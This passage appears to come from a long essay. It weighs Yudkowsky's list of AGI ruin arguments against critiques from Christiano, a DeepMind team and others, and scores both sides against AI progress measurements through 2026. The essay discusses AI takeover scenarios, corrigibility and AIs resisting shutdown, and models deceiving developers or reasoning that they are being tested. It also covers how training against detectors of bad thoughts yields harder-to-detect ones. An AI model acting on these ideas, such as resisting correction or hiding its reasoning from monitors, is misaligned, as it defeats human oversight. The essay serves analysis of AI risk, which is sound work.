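| B.4: other schemes (34–36) | 36 | none | 35 |
| C: the state of the field (37–43) | none | 39, 42 | 38, 41, 43 |

In the first row, the team agreed with MIRI more about the danger than about the response. Point 2, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, got some of the most agreement, and point 6, that somebody must carry out a pivotal act, got some of the most disagreement. Yudkowsky argues from the danger to the need for a pivotal act mainly through points 4, 5, 7 and 9, which rule out both restraint and safely weak AI. The team was divided on all four, and someone who rejects them can accept the danger without accepting that a pivotal act is needed.

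Agreement with point 2 was also less complete than it looks. One member remarked that the point depends heavily on the AI's cognitive powers being "sufficiently high". Another mostly agreed but probably rejected how Yudkowsky expects the takeover to happen. This person found it more plausible that an AI would give advice by text to many people who tend to follow it, while nobody was being very careful.

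Team members also accepted technical claims without accepting what Yudkowsky infers from them. In point 23, Yudkowsky says that corrigibility goes against consequentialist reasoning, because an agent that chooses whatever action best serves its goal has a reason to resist being shut down. The team largely agreed. But one member rejected Yudkowsky's apparent view that every AI tends toward pure consequentialism, and another thought that people could avoid building AIs that reason this way without limit.

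The survey asked for only one score per point. The team wrote that people often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much it added to the danger, and that many of them then chose something like "mostly agree" or "unclear". The team admitted that two separate scores would have been better. With only one score, the high agreement on point 23 doesn't show how worried the eight people were about it.

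The published tables also sort the answers to each point from agreement to disagreement, so a column doesn't follow one person. Suppose six of the eight respondents accepted each of the five links in an argument. The same two people might have rejected every link, so that six accepted the whole argument, or different people might have rejected different links, and possibly nobody accepted all five. Readers therefore can't tell from the tables whether anyone accepted every link that Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on.

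The team agreed least with Yudkowsky about the state of the field, and none of the points in Section C was among those with the most agreement. In point 39, Yudkowsky says he doesn't know how to train people to notice lethal problems without his help. Most of the team didn't think researchers had to come up with all the arguments themselves to make progress, and one member said that every existing research field contradicts the idea. In point 42, Yudkowsky says that a world that is going to survive would probably have a plan by now. Christiano and most of the team doubted that such a world needs the kind of plan Yudkowsky has in mind.

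In point 24, Yudkowsky distinguishes an AI that does what humanity would ideally want, without further instructions, from one that accepts correction. He thinks both are unworkable, for different reasons, and that researchers hide this from themselves by blurring the two. The team replied that researchers weren't blurring them much. It was trying to build the correctable kind and expected that the difficulties could be overcome.

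Eight people from one team are a small sample, and people who think alignment is hopeless are probably less likely to work at a company that builds AI. Some of the eight rated short summaries instead of Yudkowsky's own text. Still, they knew the subject well and had evidently taken the danger seriously.

### The lists people kept private

One commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* said that he had privately written down his disagreements with Yudkowsky's list when it came out. He found 11 points on both his list and Christiano's, including doubts about pivotal acts and about how precise the arguments for a fast takeoff were. Because he wrote his list before seeing Christiano's, the overlap is better evidence than a simple statement of agreement, although both men had been reading the same debates for years.

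Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people had been afraid of how others would take their disagreement until Christiano went first. He thought the same had happened on his own side, where people began to talk more gloomily after he said outright that everybody was going to die. He wrote that people who think they have solutions should talk.

At least some of them had more ordinary reasons. In their private list, the commenter suggested that nobody else had written anything like Yudkowsky's because it wasn't especially helpful. Another reader was working on a theory of how values form but hadn't published it because he thought a poor explanation would put people off. His draft had made sense to perhaps ten people so far.

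This reader also said that Yudkowsky's list had made him more optimistic. He had expected a gloomy post and was relieved that it contained no new kind of obstacle. He then disputed point 19, which says that no known training method can make an AI care about particular things in the world rather than about its own sensory data or rewards. He argued that human genes somehow manage this, since people reliably come to care about their families and dogs. Someone replied that evolution did not have to satisfy anyone's wishes, while the makers of an AI need it to care about the things they choose. The two ended up with a clearer statement of the problem than either had started with, agreeing that developers need a way to steer what an AI comes to value.

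In point 41, Yudkowsky wrote that because nobody else had written such a list, other people were unlikely to contribute much. Christiano replied that his own organization's report on getting AIs to reveal what they know described at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly 20 technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. He said about half of the ten overlapped with Yudkowsky's and the rest were, if anything, more important. One of the DeepMind researchers said they had often written the arguments on the list that seemed right to them. So Yudkowsky was wrong that nobody else could produce this material, though he was the one who put it in a form that many people read.

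### Which disagreements have moved

About a year later, Krakovna hadn't repeated the DeepMind survey, but she expected the team's opinions to be much the same or to have shifted somewhat toward disagreement. She was somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation because more people had endorsed concern about the risks. Language models seemed to her surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of ability. AIs also seemed to be getting useful for alignment research a bit sooner than they were getting good at deception, though she warned that this order could still change.

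In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at around 10 percent, which would be alarming for any other technology. She said that about 60 percent of her view rested on conceptual arguments and 40 percent on examples from real systems. Like Christiano, she differs from MIRI mostly over how likely a catastrophe is.

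In April 2026 the LessWrong user lc, who is not an alignment researcher, went through the list again in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. He still agreed with most of the points but thought Christiano's predictions had held up better. His main example was Christiano's forecast that early transformative AIs would learn small tasks and combine them in large projects with people, which he thought described the AI of 2026 rather well. He also thought Yudkowsky's argument relied mostly on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", much as the DeepMind researcher had said of point 2.

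He also rejected point 8, which was among the points the DeepMind team had agreed with most. It says that the best methods for solving problems people want an AI to solve will readily work on problems they would rather it didn't solve, just as anything that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. lc argued that companies now spend billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and that those skills improve much faster than the rest. A critic answered that the main skill they train is software engineering, which an AI needs to speed up AI research. Some readers thought lc had the better account of how training works, but he was surely too quick to call the point wrong.

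Several commenters defended Yudkowsky. One denied that Christiano had been so far ahead, and noted that Christiano seemed to have lost his bet with Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad. The same commenter reported a recent conversation in which Christiano gave only a 40 percent chance to a gradual takeoff by his own definition. If this second-hand report is accurate, Christiano has moved much closer to Yudkowsky on one of their oldest disagreements. MIRI has moved toward its critics on whether governments might agree to stop.

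Another reader questioned whether four calm years meant much. An AI's danger might stay near zero while its abilities rise steadily, and begin to climb only when it can reliably deceive its developers. Both men's views allow for such a calm period, so it is evidence against only those of Yudkowsky's claims that were supposed to apply before that point.

People still disagree about whether AIs will turn out badly by default. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that he had found no compelling argument that they would. He thought the arguments made catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify his career. But companies were using reinforcement learning to train AIs on tasks that lasted a week at most, so he expected the AIs to learn to seek short-term rewards rather than goals that take years to achieve.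 That argument will weaken if companies start training AIs on projects lasting months.

Shah thought a sudden jump in ability between one model and the next was pretty unlikely, and expected even an intelligence explosion to take years. He was less sure about sudden changes in character. He said a small change late in training could make a new model much more inclined to do harm than the last one, so companies should test for this before each release. This is close to Soares's view that nothing pulls a mind's goals toward what people want, except that Shah expected developers to be able to find and fix such a problem.

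He told Wiblin that his team mostly knew what to do but had more trouble doing it. Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make something else worse. This gives MIRI a reason to worry, because a company that needs months to add a known safety measure may not react in time to a new danger.

These differences matter for MIRI's plan because, as a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* pointed out, a treaty will be easier to get if technical experts support it. Many already say that the risk is real, but MIRI also has to convince them that an indefinite halt is better than trying hard to align the AIs that companies are building. In the discussion of *The Problem*, a critic said that a takeover looked about three times less likely if people would have three years to work with near-human AGIs first. Someone who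 had put the chance at 90 percent would still be left with 30 percent. Another participant doubted that anybody could forecast those three years with much confidence, and thought the real question was whether to work on improving the odds within them or on getting a pause.

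## What language-model progress since 2022 shows

How long people will have with near-human AIs depends largely on how AI improves. Companies have released several generations of language models since Yudkowsky and Christiano wrote down their expectations in 2022.

Yudkowsky expected a sudden gain in general ability, while Christiano expected gradual improvement. Christiano also expected AIs to be very useful for research, including alignment research, before they became catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky thought any AI able to make a decisive contribution could also kill everyone.

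The two also disagreed about how AIs would think. In point 33 of his list, Yudkowsky writes that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls him wildly overconfident about this. He thinks AIs may learn much of how to think by predicting human writing, because they find out at once whether each prediction was right. They might end up understanding roughly what people understand, slightly better, or they might understand less and make up for it by being fast and cheap.

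### Steady overall, sudden on single tests

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen fairly steadily. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. It has kept close to that pace, since the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra took about 13 months. So the line bends once, in 2024, but it doesn't jump. (A combination of many tests usually looks smoother than any one of them, so the index could hide a jump in a single important ability.)

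METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then works out an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes, GPT-5's at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later corrected the recent values down by up to 20 percent, and other estimates since then put the doubling time at about four months.

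By May 2026, METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements beyond that were unreliable. Its chart therefore could not have clearly shown a sudden jump from 16 hours to 160.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

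Even a perfect exponential on METR's chart wouldn't mean that each doubling was equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that can handle 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a little improvement to handle 30-minute ones, but much more to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of this range, so the chart probably exaggerates how much its first successors improved. Outside the range, each doubling does seem to take roughly the same improvement, so the later part of the curve is better evidence of steady progress.

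Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The best score by a leading model was 0.5 percent in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7 percent for Astra under the foundation's standard conditions.

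Steady improvement can produce a rise like this. Suppose a game requires 50 correct moves in a row. A player who gets 90 percent of moves right will finish about 0.5 percent of games. If the player's share of wrong moves then falls by 32 percent every month, the player will finish 34 percent of games after four months and about 60 percent after six, when about 99 percent of moves are right. Someone who saw only the success rate would think the player had suddenly learned something, even though the player had been improving at the same rate all along. The foundation doesn't score its test this way, so the close match with the real scores is partly luck.

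A score also depends on the software around the model. On the day Astra scored 62.7 percent, the same model also scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the information available to the model.

This counts against using ARC-AGI-3 as evidence for Yudkowsky's sudden gain in general ability. But if the 50 moves are steps in a plan to take over the world, an AI could improve steadily and still go from near-certain failure to probable success in half a year. A real plan would leave some room for mistakes, and people might notice the early failures, so the change could be slower or easier to see coming. Even so, steady progress on the index is weaker evidence against a surprise than it seems.

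### AI's part in AI research

AI progress could still speed up sharply if AIs do more of the work of building their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide what Claude was leading. The figure doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

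Anthropic had said in the public version of an August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

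METR also made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, and published their findings in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessment's main comparison is with Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

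| Measure | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic employees' own productivity, by their own guess | About 12 times |

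The employees' guess is much higher than the others, and METR gave it little weight. Someone can write code 12 times as fast and still have to wait for an experiment to finish. If AI made 55 percent of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would work only about twice as fast overall.

Two things could explain the low figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, so that Anthropic's index understates its models by comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts raised by METR: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

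METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by increasing its computing power faster than before. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a month and now makes two. AI then accounts for 0.8 of a unit, and people and everything else for 1.2. In Christiano's simple model, which adds the contributions of people and AIs together, AI would now supply about two fifths of the progress. (Its true share would be somewhat higher, because it was already contributing before October 2025.)

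AI is adding to the work of human researchers before it replaces them, much as Christiano predicted, and nobody has seen a model redesign itself overnight. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's researchers mostly use models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

However, Christiano's model also predicts that progress will speed up considerably as AI's contribution catches up with humans'. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident. A single doubling also can't show whether AI's improvements to itself will keep multiplying, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, or whether the acceleration will fade.

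The finding surprised many people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks the released models could have been seen as showing a single step up at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, but he sees acceleration once he includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders who track public models may therefore learn of a change in pace months late.

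In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this judgment almost four months after that date. The delay is a mild example of what Yudkowsky has long argued, that people won't recognize the important moments when they come.

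Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

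Data from other companies are less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that real work is much messier than the tests, and that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company hadn't released comparable figures. Naam and METR could both be right, since a company can make rapid progress with AI assistants that still fail at long tasks by themselves.

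### Whether the help comes where it is needed

Christiano predicted that by the time AIs could double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. If METR's estimate is about right, at least one company has nearly reached that point, so people can start to check his prediction.

The results so far are mixed. In one of METR's new tests, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. It has brought large gains in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers.

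It is fairly easy to check whether a model's test scores have improved, but hard to find out whether it would betray people given the chance. If AIs keep improving fastest at work with checkable answers, they may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. That would weaken Christiano's hope even if AI continued to improve as gradually as he expected. It would also fit Yudkowsky's view that the useful help will arrive too late, though he had different reasons for it.

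There is still little evidence for such a gap. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, and Anthropic's unreleased ones may have better judgment. Much of alignment research is ordinary engineering and statistics. Anthropic gave METR free access to models, which METR used mostly to analyze data for its assessment, so AI helped somewhat with a piece of safety work. A researcher with good ideas could also design evaluations and use AI to run them.

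Christiano has been right so far about the broader order of events. AIs have become valuable research assistants, and none has come close to overpowering humanity, although some have shown they can attack a company's computers. But a faster pace at one company doesn't show whether Yudkowsky is right that AI help won't be enough.

### Human text and alien minds

In point 32, Yudkowsky argued that words show only the surface of human thought, so imitating them probably can't produce a powerful AI unless the AI becomes strong enough to figure out the people who wrote them. Christiano thought this was fairly plausible but not obvious. In 2022 he gave about even odds that imitating human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transformed the world. He also pointed out that developers could use methods that fall between copying each step of a person's reasoning and rewarding only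 the final result.

Developers first train today's leading models to predict a huge amount of human text, and then use reinforcement learning to reward them for good results. Imitating text produced much broader abilities than many people expected, but companies got further by adding rewards. Yudkowsky's claim was about training a powerful AI *entirely* on imitation, so this success doesn't refute it. But it weakens the impression his list gives that human text would be of little use, and it fits Christiano's remark about methods in between.

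Experimental language models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares their proofs with human ones.

On the hardest problem they solved, the models took the same approach people do. The problem concerns a rule about whole numbers, and the obvious approach is to try different values, especially primes, and see what follows. On the problem that was easiest for people, the models worked quite differently. A person can see that one of the lines must lie along the side of a triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. That argument takes a sentence to explain, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove the same thing. Epoch AI suspects that the models have nothing like human spatial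 intuition.

So the models reasoned in steps that people could follow, but different things were easy for them than for people. This looks more like the slightly different mixture of strengths that Christiano described than the utterly alien mind that Yudkowsky described. However, point 33 is about what happens inside an AI, and a proof is only its output. A model could write a perfectly human proof after doing internal calculations that no person would recognize, just as a pocket calculator displays decimal numbers even though it adds in binary.

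Christiano also took this possibility seriously. In a footnote to his reply, he said that training may find opaque models of the world more efficiently than any automated version of human science could. In that case, even AIs that were trying to help would inevitably understand things that people don't. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thought nobody yet knew how far this would go.

People can also read the steps that reasoning models write out, which is how OpenAI and Apollo Research could tell when a model was reasoning that it might be in a test. But rewarding a model for right answers does nothing to keep those steps readable. Epoch AI noticed that OpenAI's Olympiad proofs were oddly clipped, more like private notes than finished answers, though it doubted that this meant much and found the logic perfectly human. Yudkowsky also warns in point 27 that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts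 partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. If models' written reasoning becomes unreadable or stops matching what they do, people will lose much of the evidence that models reason in a human way.

### The Olympiad forecast

The Olympiad also settled one of the few forecasts on which Christiano and Yudkowsky had given different odds. They first discussed it in November 2021, and Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, as identified by a rule he set.

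Google's and OpenAI's models each solved five problems in July 2025, enough for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI didn't enter and instead tested its model on the problems itself. A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes and Christiano had confirmed the result.

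Yudkowsky did better on this question, but not by much. He gave an AI gold medal a probability of 16 percent, twice Christiano's 8 percent, which earns him one bit of credit on the scale Christiano proposed. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he had put 92 percent on that outcome and Yudkowsky 84 percent. Under this rule, someone who had trusted the two men equally would now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano soon backed away from the rule because each of them had thought about the question for a few hours at most. A commenter suggested a ratio of about 1.05 to one instead. Yudkowsky had also given his 16 percent as a minimum rather than a firm estimate, and at that figure he too would have thought a gold medal unlikely.

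Christiano had said beforehand that if an AI won a gold medal, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He thought such a surprise would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort than on slow, smooth progress. He added that he would change his mind somewhat less if the AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems.

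In 2025 the models won gold without solving the hardest problem. The contest usually has two hard problems but had only one that year, and it was so hard that the models didn't even find the right answer. Epoch AI rated the other five no harder than problems AI could already solve. In May, for example, Google had announced that a model had solved a harder problem from the American national competition. Each model got only one attempt and made no mistakes in five proofs, so the models had become more reliable, but they hadn't shown a new kind of ability. Christiano had anticipated this in 2022, noting that an AI with four chances at gold would probably get at least one fairly easy contest.

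He had also warned that the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field in which he had never worked. Few people had been trying to build AIs that prove theorems, so there was no trend to extrapolate and no crowded industry to keep progress smooth. The result is therefore a reason to trust his sense of timing somewhat less, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a heavily funded technology can improve suddenly.

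### Scoring predictions about the end

Some of the evidence since 2022 distinguishes the two views, but Yudkowsky's allows for much of what Christiano predicted.

| Evidence by late 2026 | Yudkowsky's view | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise on Epoch AI's index | Allowed, if the jump comes later | Predicted |
| Sudden rises on single tests | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI speeding up AI research by helping people | Allowed as an early stage | Predicted |
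| Judgment lagging behind checkable work | Fits his doubts about useful help | A problem for his hopes about alignment research |
| Proofs that people can follow | Some evidence against alien thought | Fits |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | At least 16 percent | 8 percent |
| No catastrophe so far | Expected | Expected |

Yudkowsky can reply that the models of 2026 haven't reached the level his argument is about. He wrote in point 23 that many of an AI's reasons to resist correction may appear only at high levels of intelligence. The reply is consistent with his original argument, since he made this point in 2022, before these models existed.

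But if a prediction applies only near the end, nobody can score it beforehand. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often identifies something that will matter in the long run and then asserts without argument that it will also matter soon. Christiano's example was AIs reading each other's code to cooperate. He expected early AIs to be far too messy for that, and thought they would have to judge each other by behavior, as people do. Yudkowsky could say that the prediction doesn't apply yet, but Christiano objected that it still had to come true early enough to affect what people should do now.

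The lack of a catastrophe between 2022 and 2026 is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view. If his view implied a 90 percent chance of getting through those years without one, and a rival view implied 99 percent, someone who began by giving each view a 50 percent chance should now give Yudkowsky's about 48 percent. The steady progress shown by the index deserves more weight, but only to the extent that his view made such progress less likely at this stage.

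Before anyone builds a superintelligence, some events could still change which view the evidence favors. If one company released a model 15 points ahead of all its rivals on Epoch AI's index, a year's lead at the recent pace, Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden gain would look much more plausible. If AIs still too weak to take over began to solve alignment problems, and people could confirm the solutions, that would support Christiano. A similar test for Soares's sharp left turn would be harder to find.

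MIRI wrote in 2024 that it should drop any "stereotypical" MIRI belief that turned out to be wrong. It has already changed its mind about governments. The rule would be easier to apply to the technical argument if MIRI said which results, at which level of ability, would count as failures.

Yudkowsky looked for other bets and suggested three outcomes that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a $10 trillion training run for one AI model, and the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and thought the $10 trillion model would come only after people had dealt with the danger from unaligned AI. He was willing to bet on the economy, with Yudkowsky winning if growth jumped from under 10 percent one year to 50 percent the next, or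 if it became clear that AI was about to transform everything before several years of fast growth could happen. Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky probably couldn't collect his winnings until just before the world ended.
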